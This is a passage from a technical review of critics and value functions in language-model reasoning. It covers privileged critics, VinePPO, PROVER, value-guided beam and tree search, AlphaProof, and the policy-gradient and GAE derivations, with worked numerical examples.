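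*Privy to the Foil* (Liang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar method on separate mathematics benchmarks. Its critic receives two other attempts at the same problem, one correct and one incorrect when both exist. It receives the reference answer only when all the other attempts have failed. The attempts come from the group of eight that the policy already generates for training, so the method needs no extra sampling.

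| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.2% | 48.3% |
| DAPO, a refinement of GRPO | 46.2% | 49.3% |
| PPO | 43.5% | 47.9% |
| PPO with a privileged critic | 50.3% | 51.6% |

These are averages over five competition benchmarks, and the privileged critic led on each one at both sizes. It also explained more of the variance in outcomes than a standard critic. Explained variance can rise simply because other attempts show how hard the problem is. But GRPO also uses the results of other attempts, and the privileged critic beat it by 5.1 and 3.3 points. Liang and colleagues found that critics much smaller than the policy still outperformed full-size standard critics.

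Seeing the answer or other attempts must help a critic by making the value of a prefix easier to compute or learn. *Le Critique* also suggests this for information that the critic could in principle work out. In Sudoku, for example, checking a move against the completed grid is much easier than solving the puzzle. Liang and colleagues instead describe the standard critic's problem as a lack of information, but a perfect critic would gain nothing from the extra text, because the true value of the prefix for a fixed policy is the same with or without it. The answer to a mathematics problem follows from the problem itself, and other attempts are independent samples, so they don't affect how the policy will continue this one.

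*Le Critique* also introduces TETHER, which mixes the critic's score with the average grade of the other responses. Training starts with the average alone and shifts weight to the critic as its predictions improve. Each batch uses a weight fitted on earlier batches, because fitting it on the batch's own outcomes would violate the independence condition. TETHER beat an ordinary critic on all four tasks tested. It beat the average alone on two, matched it on CodeIO and fell short on Sudoku. These results make TETHER a fairly safe way to add a critic whose quality is unknown.

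### Replacing the critic with continuations

Kazemnejad and colleagues' VinePPO keeps PPO's update but drops the critic. The policy generates a response, and a program divides it into steps at line breaks or punctuation. From the end of each step, the current policy generates nine continuations, which give a Monte Carlo estimate of the prefix's value. Each token's credit is the change in value across its step. The policy isn't trained on the continuations.

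The method relies on a language model's ability to continue from any prefix after processing it, whereas most simulated environments can restart only from the beginning.

In one of the paper's examples, a problem gives f(x) = 2x − 3 and g(f(x)) = 5 − 4x and asks for g(4). The policy sets out to find f(4), but the problem requires the x for which f(x) = 4. That step receives −0.6, and the steps after it receive zero because the attempt has already failed. In a solution to a parabola problem, the two steps that complete the square receive +0.2 and +0.5.

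Another example shows the noise in these estimates. While adding two fractions correctly, the policy writes two routine steps that receive scores of −0.3 and +0.4. When values are near 0.5, the difference between two estimates, each from nine continuations, has a standard error of about 0.24. Neighbouring steps also share the estimate made between them, so if that estimate happens to be too low, the first step looks harmful and the second looks helpful. This may explain the two scores here.

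These errors average out over many samples, whereas the standard critic's errors were often systematic. It gave high scores to some prefixes that almost always failed and low scores to some that almost always succeeded. In the accuracy test described earlier, 70 to 90% of VinePPO's estimates fell within 0.05 of the reference value, compared with at most about 65% of the critic's scores. Unlike the critic, VinePPO also became more accurate later in the response, as the outcome became more certain. VinePPO's 70 to 90% depends on many prefixes having a nearly certain outcome. If the true value is 0.50, the closest possible estimates from nine continuations are 4/9 and 5/9, and both miss by more than 0.05.

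VinePPO reached higher accuracy than PPO, GRPO and other baselines on GSM8K and MATH with both models tested. Each training step took longer than PPO's, at 583 seconds instead of 312 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 380 instead of 80 for the 1.1-billion-parameter model. In total training time, VinePPO still matched PPO's best accuracy on MATH 1.5 times faster with the larger model and 3.0 times faster with the smaller. (The smaller model needed one-ninth as many steps, so the average step times suggest a factor nearer 1.9.) Sampling nine continuations per prefix also gave better results than sampling one or three, and took less time to reach them.

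Because VinePPO and PPO shared all their other settings, the comparison is good evidence that more accurate values can improve a policy. But the responses had at most 1,024 tokens, which kept the continuations short.

A 24,000-token response, a realistic length for hard competition mathematics, contains 200 steps of 120 tokens. Sampling nine continuations from each boundary produces 1,800 continuations. If they end at about the same point as the original response, they average 12,000 tokens each and total 21.6 million tokens, or 900 times the length of the response. Doubling the response length would quadruple this total, because there would be twice as many boundaries and each continuation would be twice as long. Using ten steps of 2,400 tokens would reduce the total to 1.08 million, or 45 times the response length, but all 2,400 tokens in a step would then receive the same credit.

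### Sampling only around a chosen segment

If most steps barely affect the outcome, most of this sampling is wasted. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) presents PROVER, a method that samples only around one segment that another language model selects. The researchers tested it on agents that act over many turns.

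PROVER samples eight attempts per GRPO group and uses only groups with one to three successes. A judge, here the small commercial model GPT-5.4 mini, compares the shortest successful attempt with the failed ones and picks up to four consecutive turns that may have made the difference. PROVER restores the state just before and just after those turns, and the policy makes eight new attempts from each point. If the success rate is higher from the later point, the difference becomes extra credit for the tokens in those turns.

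The table gives average success rates over three environments: household tasks in a text simulator, online shopping, and question answering with a search tool.

| Method | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.1% | 60.1% |
| GRPO with as many extra attempts as PROVER | 53.6% | 59.8% |
| Continuations at fixed points in every successful attempt | 50.5% | 60.6% |
| PROVER | 59.4% | 64.4% |

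Extra attempts alone didn't help GRPO, so PROVER's gain came from how it used them. The choice of segment mattered too. With random segments, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 59.7%, no better than GRPO. On the search task, only 19.5% of random segments showed a positive effect, compared with 62.5% of those picked by GPT-5.4 mini. Replacing it with the full GPT-5.4, a stronger judge, lowered success rates in all three environments. Jung and colleagues didn't compare the method with a trained critic.

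For the 4-billion-parameter model, PROVER made the policy generate 2.4% more tokens on the household tasks, 11.6% more on shopping and 16.8% more on search. Each training step took 10% longer on the household tasks and 62% longer on search, and the judge cost between 4 and 11 US cents per step.

PROVER's credit is biased upwards because it keeps positive differences and discards negative ones. Suppose a segment has no effect and the success rate is 0.5 before and after it. With eight attempts from each point, the measured difference will be positive 40% of the time, and the average bonus will be about 0.10. Discarding negative differences also means that a harmful segment in a successful attempt keeps the positive credit GRPO gives it. The researchers acknowledge that their full update is not an unbiased policy gradient.

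### What each method costs and needs

The table uses the per-unit compute figures from *Bringing Value Models Back* for a rough comparison on the 24,000-token response. It assumes that critics are as large as the policy and that PROVER's segment lies in the middle of the response. The PROVER figure is for a group that qualifies for sampling and excludes the judge's compute.

| Method | Computation relative to PPO | What it needs besides graded outcomes |
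|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.6 | Several responses per problem |
| PPO with a standard critic | 1.0 | Nothing more |
| Critic that sees a short answer | About 1.0 | A reference answer |
| Critic that sees two other attempts | About 1.9 | Several graded responses per problem |
| GenAC | 2.1 | A description of the policy |
| VinePPO, 200 steps | About 100 | A way to restart from any prefix |
| VinePPO, ten steps | About 5.6 | A way to restart from any prefix |
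| PROVER | About 0.7 | Restarts, a judge, and both successes and failures |

These figures count arithmetic operations, and actual running times can differ widely. Generating text is slow because tokens come one at a time, but a server can produce many continuations at once. A critic for a 7-billion-parameter policy also needs 112 gigabytes of memory during training. VinePPO and PROVER avoid this use of memory. In *Le Critique*, training with the group average took two to four machines, and either kind of critic required two more machines with eight graphics processors each.

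When a reference answer exists, showing it to the critic is the improvement that requires the least computation. It adds almost none and can leave the average update unchanged. Without a reference answer, the critic can use other graded attempts instead, which requires a moderate amount of computation. Sampling continuations doesn't depend on a critic's ability to generalise, but it requires many restarts. Restarting is easy in a mathematics solution and harder for an agent that has changed files or placed an order, because the system must restore the environment as well as the text.

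## Choosing the next step with a value function

A critic can improve a model's answers without changing the model's weights. The model proposes several next steps, the critic scores the resulting prefixes, and the search continues from the best ones. Any gain therefore comes from how the search allocates computation.

An idealised example shows how large the gain could be. Suppose a solution takes ten steps, and the policy gets each step right 80% of the time and never repairs a mistake. A single attempt succeeds 10.7% of the time, and at least one of four attempts succeeds 36.5% of the time. If the policy instead writes four candidates for each step, and a perfect critic picks a correct one whenever one exists, the solution succeeds 98.4% of the time. This takes about as much generated text as four full attempts, but a mistake wastes only one step instead of a whole attempt. Real critics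 are far from perfect, so the gain in practice is smaller.

### Beam search

Beam search keeps a fixed number of unfinished solutions, b, and considers K candidates in each round. Yu and colleagues use this version with OVM, their critic trained on outcomes:

1. The policy writes K first steps, and the critic scores each one.
2. The search keeps the b prefixes with the highest scores and discards the rest.
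3. The policy writes K/b continuations of each remaining prefix, which gives K new candidates.
4. The search repeats steps 2 and 3 until all b solutions are complete, then returns the one with the highest score.

Here is the start of such a search on the divisibility problem, with invented scores, K = 4 and b = 2.

| Round | Candidate | Score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Subtract the multiples of 2 or 3 from 90 | 0.70 | Yes |
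| 1 | Look for a pattern in each run of six numbers | 0.65 | Yes |
| 1 | Test all 90 numbers one by one | 0.30 | No |
| 1 | List the primes and adjust the list | 0.30 | No |
| 2 | First plan, with the false total of 75 | 0.05 | No |
| 2 | First plan, with the correct total of 60 | 0.95 | Yes |
| 2 | Second plan: two numbers in every six qualify | 0.90 | Yes |
| 2 | Second plan: one number in every six qualifies | 0.04 | No |

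The search drops the false total immediately, so the policy doesn't have to correct it later. But beam search can't return to a discarded prefix, even if the prefix was good and its score was wrongly low. The policy generates K steps at every depth, which adds up to about as much text as K complete solutions, so a fair comparison gives the alternatives K complete solutions too.

### Monte Carlo tree search

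Monte Carlo tree search stores the prefixes it has visited in a tree and can go back to them. It repeatedly selects a promising prefix, adds a step, scores the result, and updates the average score of every prefix on the path. A common selection rule, which Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking with Linear-in-Depth Search-Space Growth*, use in their comparisons, picks the next step with the largest

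v + c · √( ln N / (n + 1) )

Here v is the average score found so far after that step, n is the number of visits to the step, N is the number of visits to the prefix before it, and c sets the weight on exploration. The second term is a bonus for steps the search has seldom tried.

Suppose N is 20 and c is 0.5. Step A has an average of 0.60 after 14 visits, and step B has an average of 0.50 after 5. Their totals are 0.60 + 0.22 = 0.82 and 0.50 + 0.35 = 0.85, so the search tries B despite its lower average. If that visit returns a score of 0.20, B's average drops to 0.45 and its total to 0.78, so the search chooses A next.

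The main drawback is the size of the tree. With four options at each of 20 steps, there are about a trillion complete paths. A search with limited compute therefore tends to use it on comparing early steps, and the policy finishes the solutions with little guidance.

### What guidance adds to scoring finished solutions

A critic can also score complete solutions, so a test of guidance has to show that scoring intermediate steps works better than scoring only complete solutions. Yu and colleagues compared the two with a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on GSM8K and on the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24.

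| Method | GSM8K, K = 20 | GSM8K, K = 100 | Game of 24, K = 20 | Game of 24, K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 53.3% | 57.4% | 10.3% | 11.7% |
| Highest-scoring finished solution | 65.5% | 71.9% | 65.3% | 95.3% |
| Beam search with OVM | 69.0% | 73.8% | 78.7% | 98.3% |

Most of the improvement over majority voting comes from scoring finished solutions. Guiding the search added 13.4 points in the Game of 24 with 20 samples, but only 2 to 4 points on GSM8K. With the stronger Mistral 7B, it added 0.8 points on GSM8K with 20 samples and nothing with 100. These figures slightly favour the search because the researchers reported the best beam size for each number of samples.

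The Game of 24 suits a value function because correct arithmetic often leads nowhere. Given 4, 4, 10 and 10, a player can compute 10 − 10 = 0, which is true but leaves 0, 4 and 4, from which no combination makes 24. Computing 10 × 10 = 100 leads to (100 − 4)/4 = 24. Yu and colleagues compared labels for whether a step was correct with labels for whether it was also helpful. The two agreed 98.6% of the time on GSM8K but only 56.9% of the time in the Game of 24, where a process reward model trained on correctness alone failed to guide the search. (Process advantage verifiers, a related approach, score the progress a step makes under a different policy.)

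### Value-Guided Search on long reasoning

*Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied beam search to models that reason at length. A response from such a model can contain hundreds of line breaks, many in the middle of a thought, so it doesn't divide neatly into steps. The search works with blocks of a fixed length, and the critic gives a score at every token.

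To train the critic, the researchers had DeepSeek models of four sizes write 14 solutions to each problem. They cut each solution at four random points, and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, wrote a new ending from each cut. This produced 56 graded endings per problem. Removing problems with no correct ending left 2.5 million reasoning traces on about 45,000 problems.

The critic also has 1.5 billion parameters. At every token of an ending, it predicts whether the response will be correct, be wrong or hit the length limit, and the probability of "correct" serves as the value. The larger models write only the beginnings, and the small model writes every ending. All the labels therefore reflect the same policy's chance of success, while the varied beginnings expose the critic to prefixes that this policy might rarely write.

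During the search, the policy writes two blocks of 4,096 tokens from each unfinished solution, and the search keeps half of the candidates. Larger budgets are split among several independent searches. At the end, the finished solutions vote on the answer, with each vote weighted by the critic's score. The table gives the small model's average accuracy on four American competitions, the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME and HMMT. All methods except the first have a budget of 256 generations. (The paper's abstract gives the budget for the 45.7% result as 64, but its results table gives 256.)

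| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One response | 19.4% |
| Majority vote | 39.7% |
| Vote weighted by the critic | 43.2% |
| Guided search with a weighted vote | 45.7% |

Of the 6.0 points gained over majority voting, 3.5 come from weighting the votes and 2.5 from using the value function to choose blocks during generation. The second gain is only roughly twice the reported variation of 1.0 to 1.4 points, but another experiment supports it. When the researchers picked blocks at random and kept the weighted vote, accuracy was lower at every budget. The gain over majority voting varied between competitions. Accuracy rose from 71.0% to 72.0% on AIME 2024 and from 24.3% to 32.8% on HMMT 2025.

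Scoring takes less than 1% of the computation needed to generate the text, and guided search matched the accuracy of majority voting with a much smaller budget. Its responses were also 12% shorter on average (11,219 tokens versus 12,793). On some benchmarks, up to half of the unguided model's responses hit the length limit, so part of the gain may come from avoiding rambling attempts, which a critic could detect without judging the mathematics.

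An average response of 11,219 tokens contains fewer than three full blocks, so the critic makes only a few choices per solution. Smaller blocks allow more choices but lowered accuracy. This fits the evidence that critics are poor at comparing short steps and better at telling attempts apart after several thousand tokens. Keeping half of the candidates worked better than keeping fewer.

The same critic helped larger models, though less reliably. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 56.4% with guided search, compared with 50.5% with majority voting. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the figures were 61.0% and 59.6%. On AIME 2025, guidance lowered the largest model's accuracy from 67.0% to 59.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that this model's reasoning differs too much from the critic's training data. These comparisons don't separate the effect of guidance from that of weighted voting, so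 guidance alone may contribute less than the differences between these scores.

### Reusing a critic from training

Training a critic just for search takes extra work, but some training methods already produce one. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-step Reasoning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) presents OREO, which trains a policy and a critic together on a fixed collection of graded solutions. It trains both to fit the relation between values and log probability ratios that VIMPO also uses. OREO's critic is a separate network, however, and its value includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model, so it isn't exactly a probability of success.

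After training, the critic guides a beam search that keeps B prefixes and generates B continuations of each. With B = 7 and a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose by 11.4% on GSM8K and 17.9% on a 500-problem subset of MATH, relative to greedy decoding. Greedy decoding generates a single solution from the most probable tokens, while the search generates 49 candidate steps at every depth, so these figures don't show whether a majority vote with the same computation as the search would do as well. In a simulated household, where an agent can't preview the result of an action, the critic chose among several proposed actions. Success rates levelled off at about five proposals.

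### When a wider search gives worse answers

A larger search gives the policy more chances to write a good step, but also more chances to write a bad step that the critic overrates. *Scaling Flaws* measured the effect by comparing guided search with unguided sampling on GSM8K and MATH. It used coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct finished solution. With one finished solution per problem, guided search had higher coverage than unguided sampling. With 32 on MATH, its coverage was about 20 points lower when guided by an outcome-trained critic and nearly 30 points lower when guided by a process reward model. Guided search generated eight candidates per finished solution, so it used roughly eight times as much text as unguided sampling.

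The gap was widest on hard and unfamiliar problems. For DeepSeekMath 7B with 32 finished solutions, the critic-guided search was 3.1 points behind on the easiest MATH problems and 23.9 points behind on the hardest. When the researchers left the hardest level out of the training data, the gap on that level grew to 32.8 points. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* attributes 77% to 89% of failed critic-guided searches to rounds in which the critic discarded every prefix that could still succeed. This may overstate how many failures the critic caused, because on MATH a prefix counted as able to succeed if any of 16 continuations did, and even poor prefixes often pass that test.

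Picking the highest score favours errors in the critic's favour. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, analyse a pool of n candidates with exactly one correct one. The others are all worse by the same amount, Δ, and every score contains a random error with standard deviation σ. The best score among the wrong candidates is then too high by about

σ · √( 2 ln(n − 1) )

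This exceeds Δ once n passes 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²), which is about 8 candidates when Δ is twice σ and about 91 when it is three times σ. A modest improvement in the critic can therefore allow a much wider search.

The limit depends on the assumption that a larger pool still contains only one correct candidate. If the share of correct candidates stays constant, and the critic's scoring errors are normally distributed with the same spread for all candidates, a candidate with a higher score is always more likely to be correct, so a larger pool helps. Wider search then does harm only if the critic systematically overrates certain wrong steps.

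Suppose half of the steps a policy might write next have a value of 0.70, 45% have a value of 0.20, and the other 5% contain a persuasive mistake and have a value of 0.05. The critic scores the first two groups correctly but gives the third a score of 0.80.

| Candidates | Chance that the mistake is among them | Average value of the chosen step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.44 |
| 4 | 19% | 0.56 |
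| 8 | 34% | 0.48 |
| 16 | 56% | 0.34 |
| 64 | 96% | 0.07 |

A small search helps because it avoids the ordinary bad steps. A large one almost always finds the persuasive mistake and picks it.

Dalal and colleagues compared two scores for guiding beam search on 5,975 questions in ten subjects, using three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One score was perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to a model. The other came from the Math-Shepherd process reward model. Widening the beam from one prefix to four changed accuracy by −5.4 to +0.1 points with perplexity, and by +3.4 to +8.9 points with the reward model. Whether search helped thus depended on the quality of the score. Results with the reward model were best at the widest setting, so the experiment didn't reach a width at which search with the better score became harmful.

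### Small errors over many steps

Errors can also build up over a long solution. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) studies a simple form of guidance that draws each next step with probability proportional to π(a | s) · V̂(s′), the policy's probability times the critic's score. With exact values, this produces only correct responses, in the same proportions as the unguided policy. The paper shows that small errors in the critic's scores can spoil this result.

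In their example, a response is a string of the letters a, b and c, and it is correct if it contains no c. Suppose the critic overrates every prefix ending in a by 10%. The guided policy then writes the letter a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. Over 10,000 letters it writes about 5,238 a's, whereas correct responses normally contain 5,000, give or take about 50. No score is off by more than 10%, yet the output has far more a's than a typical correct response. Every string is still correct here, so the error harms only the variety of the output.

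In a second example, the critic's scores arrive one step late. They give no help in choosing the next step, but they do show whether the previous one was a mistake. The researchers' algorithm, VGB, uses this information by going back. From a given prefix, it makes a random move with these weights:

- to each possible next prefix s′, the weight π(a | s) · V̂(s′)
- back to the previous prefix, the weight V̂(s)

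(The random walk also stays where it is half the time, which ensures that it settles into a stable pattern.) Suppose the critic scores the false total of 75 at 0.60 and detects the error only one step later, when the scores fall to 0.05. At the false total, going back has a weight of 0.60 and all the ways forward have a combined weight of 0.05, so 92% of moves go back.

If the critic's scores are always within a factor of 1 + ε of the true values, and the algorithm can check finished responses exactly, the distribution of VGB's complete responses can be made as close as desired to the ideal one. The number of moves grows in proportion to H²(1 + ε)⁴, up to logarithmic factors, where H is the number of steps in a response. The walk may stop at an unfinished response, and restarting it until it ends at a complete one brings the total to about H³. The researchers note that a known refinement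 would reduce this to H². For critics that are accurate only on average, they prove the weaker result that VGB is not much less likely than the ideal sampler to produce most of the responses that sampler gives.

The guarantee replaces exponential growth with polynomial growth, but the polynomial is still large. With exact values, forward and backward moves are equally likely, so progress is slow. H² is 529 million moves for a response of 23,000 tokens, but only 100 for ten large blocks. The accuracy condition is also hard to meet. In the earlier example of pooled prefixes, the critic gives a total of 0.69 instead of 0.05. That is an error of a factor of 13.8, and its fourth power is about 36,000.

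The experiments were small. When completing strings of balanced brackets, VGB with a trained critic traded off accuracy and variety better than simpler methods. When a model with half a billion parameters wrote test cases for Python functions, VGB brought the distribution of response lengths closer to the ideal. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that these benefits mostly required more computation. The work makes a good case for backtracking when a critic's judgments are late or slightly wrong, but the experiments don't cover long mathematical reasoning.

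### Results from 2026

Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, sample steps instead of picking the one with the highest score. Their method proposes one step at a time and accepts it with a probability equal to the product of two scores, one for whether the step is correct and one for how promising the prefix is. A step with scores of 0.9 and 0.5 has a 45% chance of being accepted. After a fixed number of rejections, the method picks one of the rejected steps, giving more weight to those with better scores. It writes several solutions this way and takes a majority vote.

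Weaker steps can still be accepted, so one overrated step doesn't end up in every solution. The method had higher average accuracy than beam search and weighted voting on five benchmarks in mathematics, science, common sense and logic. The models had 1.5 to 4 billion parameters and wrote short solutions, averaging three to eleven steps. At the standard setting, the method reached its limit on proposals in about 46% of steps. Its theoretical guarantee of exact sampling applies only before that limit, so it covers only about half of the method's choices.

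Xu and colleagues instead limit the size of the tree with WLTS, a method that allows at most W prefixes at each depth. Once a depth is full, the search can extend only prefixes at that depth or deeper, so it moves forward but can still backtrack somewhat. The table shows average accuracy over four benchmarks and the average number of generated tokens per problem.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
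|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring finished solution | 54.3% (15,100) | 30.7% (39,300) | 38.8% (36,400) |
| Beam search | 56.9% (10,400) | 34.4% (49,300) | 40.7% (47,900) |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 56.1% (65,100) | 35.0% (110,500) | 41.2% (115,400) |
| WLTS | 62.4% (21,300) | 38.4% (32,900) | 45.7% (29,700) |

Ordinary tree search gained 2 to 4 points over scoring finished solutions but generated about three to four times as many tokens. WLTS did better with fewer tokens on both Qwen models. It can also stop when enough finished solutions agree on an answer, which is a form of voting, but the comparison has no majority-vote baseline. The scores came from a process reward model for Llama and from the models' own yes-or-no judgements for Qwen, so the results are evidence about guided search in general more than about critics trained on outcomes.

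These experiments provide little evidence about models trained to reason at length. Qwen3-8B solved only 22.4% of the AIME 2024 problems without search, far below what it can reach in its long-reasoning mode, so the experiments probably used shorter solutions. Value-Guided Search provides better evidence because it tested distilled DeepSeek models. Guidance helped these models, but its advantage over voting shrank as they grew. A critic may add less to a model that already checks its work and abandons bad approaches, since the model is doing part of the search itself.

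### Searching for formal proofs

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combines a policy, a value estimate and tree search, following the design of the company's board-game program AlphaZero. It writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer checks every step. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, report that AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

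One network both proposes proof steps and estimates how many more steps the proof will need. Each step has a reward of −1, so a value of −5 is an estimate of about five more steps. When a step splits the problem into several parts, the proof must complete all of them, and the value is the hardest part's value. The search uses these estimates to decide which unfinished proof to extend.

Exact checking makes the value function's task easier. Lean rejects an invalid step at once, so a false total of 75 could never become a high-scoring prefix. The value function only has to estimate whether a valid step is useful. An overrated step can waste computation, but it can't make the system accept a wrong proof. Lean also shows what remains to be proved, so two different routes can reach the same state, which never happens in ordinary text.

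Some problems remain hard to search even with exact checking. Raising AlphaProof's computing budget per problem from two minutes to 12 hours on one of Google's TPU chips increased its success rate on Olympiad number theory from 38.6% to 61.3%, but on combinatorics only from 11.2% to 13.5%.

### Training on what the search finds

Search can also improve the policy. If guided search produces better solutions than the policy does alone, the policy can train on those solutions. It then proposes better steps, which improves the next search.

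In the earlier example, the policy picks a good opening, worth 0.70, or a clumsy one, worth 0.30, equally often. A search that draws openings in proportion to π(a | s) · V(s′) picks the good one 70% of the time. If the policy learns to do the same and otherwise continues as before, its success rate rises from 0.50 to 0.7 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.58. In general, the gain from changing one choice in this way is

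Var(V(s′)) / V(s)

where the variance is taken over the policy's possible next steps. Nothing improves if all the options are equally good, and the gain is largest where the choice matters most. The policy has then absorbed part of the search and no longer needs the critic for that choice.

The calculation assumes exact values. If the critic rated the clumsy opening higher, training would make the policy choose it more often, and the next round of search would start from a worse policy. Checking the final result limits this damage. In AlphaProof, every proof that the search completes has been checked and can be trusted, and the system learned from millions of formal problems this way.

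DeepSeek tried a similar loop for ordinary text and gave it up. According to the DeepSeek-R1 report, the team had the model tag its reasoning steps and used a pre-trained critic to guide a Monte Carlo tree search for answers. The team then trained both the policy and the critic on the results and repeated the process. Text has far more possible continuations than chess, so the team limited how many the search could try from each prefix, which sometimes trapped it among mediocre solutions. The critic influenced every step of the search, but the team found it hard to train one accurate enough for each round to improve on the last.

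The report still concludes that tree search with a pre-trained critic can improve answers when the model's weights stay fixed. The attempt to make the policy and the critic repeatedly improve each other failed. This is harder because the critic has to stay accurate as the policy changes, and solutions it overrated in one round can become training data for the next.

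## Improving the model with step-by-step credit

Search chooses among the steps a policy generates, while reinforcement learning changes the policy so that it generates better steps without search. During this training, a critic can help determine how much credit each token gets.

### Why favouring good steps improves the policy

Let J(π) be the success rate of the current policy and J(π′) that of an updated one. The performance-difference identity, which *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) credits to Kakade and Langford, relates the two through the advantages A(s, a) of the current policy:

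J(π′) − J(π) = average, over responses written by π′, of Σ A(s, a)

For text, the proof is short. A step's advantage is the change in value it causes, so the advantages along a response add up to the final result minus the value of the bare problem. The final result averages J(π′) over the new policy's responses, and the value of the bare problem averages J(π) over problems. The average total advantage is therefore J(π′) − J(π).

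In the earlier example with openings that have values of 0.70 and 0.30, raising the good opening's share from 50% to 70% gives an average advantage of 0.7 × 0.20 − 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.08. Later steps add zero on average, so the identity gives the same rise from 0.50 to 0.58. More generally, an update can't lower the success rate if the new policy's average advantage is zero or higher at every prefix.

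This guarantee requires correct advantages, averaged over responses from the new policy. Training has only responses from the old policy, so in practice it weights each prefix by how often the old policy reached it. *Align and Filter* (2026) notes that this approximation matches the identity only to first order, which makes it reliable only for small updates.

Suppose a policy takes route A 90% of the time and route B 10% of the time, and the routes succeed 50% and 60% of the time. Its overall success rate is 51%. An update makes it always take route B, but because the same network parameters affect many choices, the update also lowers route B's success rate to 30%. The approximation adds 9 percentage points for the switch and subtracts only 3 for route B's 30-point decline, because the old policy took route B only 10% of the time. It therefore predicts a gain of 6 points, while the true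 success rate falls by 21. An update one-tenth as large in the same direction would have raised the success rate to 51.3%.

Trust-region methods therefore limit how far one update can move the policy. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a version of the guarantee that subtracts a penalty for the largest policy change at any state. The penalty contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount on later rewards. Language-model training normally uses γ = 1, which makes the penalty infinite, so this version guarantees nothing in that setting. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) restates the principle for language models as a limit on the largest change in next-token probabilities.

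Errors in the critic also weaken the guarantee. *Trust Region Policy Optimization with Optimal Transport Discrepancies* (2022) proves, for its own update rule, that the guaranteed improvement shrinks in proportion to the largest error in the estimated advantages. Small errors can add up over a long response. Random errors would partly cancel, but if each of 23,000 advantages is off by 0.0001 in the same direction, their sum is off by 2.3, more than any possible change in a success rate.

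### The update and its estimate of credit

The policy gradient is the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters raises the success rate fastest:

∇J = average, over responses, of Σ A(s, a) · ∇ ln π(a | s)

Moving the parameters along ∇ ln π(a | s) makes token a more likely after prefix s. The advantage scales each token's update, and its sign determines whether the update makes the token more or less likely.

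PPO usually makes several updates from one batch of responses, so it tracks the ratio ρ between a token's current probability and its probability when the policy wrote the response. With Â as the estimated advantage, PPO maximises the average of

min( ρ · Â, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Â )

where "clip" keeps ρ within the given range. Once a token with positive credit has become more than 1 + ε times as likely, the objective stops rewarding further increases. The same applies in reverse to tokens with negative credit. With ε = 0.2, a favoured token can go from a probability of 0.10 to 0.12, or from 0.80 to 0.96, before the incentive disappears.

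The true advantages are unknown, so PPO usually estimates them with generalized advantage estimation (GAE), a method from *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015). It starts from the changes in the critic's score V̂. For every step but the last, the change is

δ_t = V̂(s_{t+1}) − V̂(s_t)

and for the last step it is the outcome minus the critic's last score, R − V̂(s_T). The credit for step t is then

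Â_t = δ_t + λ · δ_{t+1} + λ² · δ_{t+2} + …

The number λ, which ranges from 0 to 1, sets how much weight each step's credit gives to later changes in score. At λ = 0, each step gets credit only for its own change in score, which is full bootstrapping. At λ = 1, the intermediate scores cancel and the credit is R − V̂(s_t), the outcome minus the critic's score before the step, so the critic serves only as a baseline.

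The solution to the divisibility problem reaches the correct answer, and the values before its four steps are 0.50, 0.70, 0.05 and 0.60. With a perfect critic, the steps get the following credit.

| Step | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | Group mean of 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good setup | +0.20 | +0.06 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| False claim | −0.65 | −0.28 | +0.30 | +0.50 |
| Withdrawal | +0.55 | +0.75 | +0.95 | +0.50 |
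| Finish | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.50 |

The last column subtracts the average reward of a group in which half the responses succeed. Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which would double these credits to +1. The Dr. GRPO variant omits this division.

At λ = 1, the false claim gets positive credit even with a perfect critic, because this response happened to recover. The credit is the response's final reward of 1 minus the 0.70 expected before the claim. Out of 100 responses that make the claim, 5 recover and give it +0.30, while the other 95 fail and give it −0.70. The average is −0.65, which equals the claim's advantage. Training therefore makes the claim less likely overall, even though it rewards the claim in this response.

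The group mean also penalises the claim on average, by 0.45 instead of 0.65. Every alternative gets 0.20 more credit too, so the difference between the claim and its alternatives stays the same.

A credit estimate that is correct on average can still need many responses to be precise. The good setup gets +0.50 when the response succeeds and −0.50 when it fails, so its credit has a standard deviation of 0.46 around an average of 0.20. Reducing the standard error to 0.10 takes about 21 responses with this setup. Bootstrapping is attractive because, with a perfect critic and λ = 0, a single response gives exactly +0.20.

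### Which critic errors cancel

The earlier proof for privileged critics also applies to ordinary ones, so subtracting the score a critic gives before a step leaves the average update unchanged, even if that score is wrong. The choice between the two openings illustrates both this result and its limit.

Suppose one parameter controls the choice, and raising it favours the good opening. In the standard parameterisation, ∇ ln π is +0.5 for the good opening and −0.5 for the clumsy one when both are equally likely. With a baseline b, the average update is

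0.5 × 0.5 × (0.70 − b) − 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.30 − b) = 0.10

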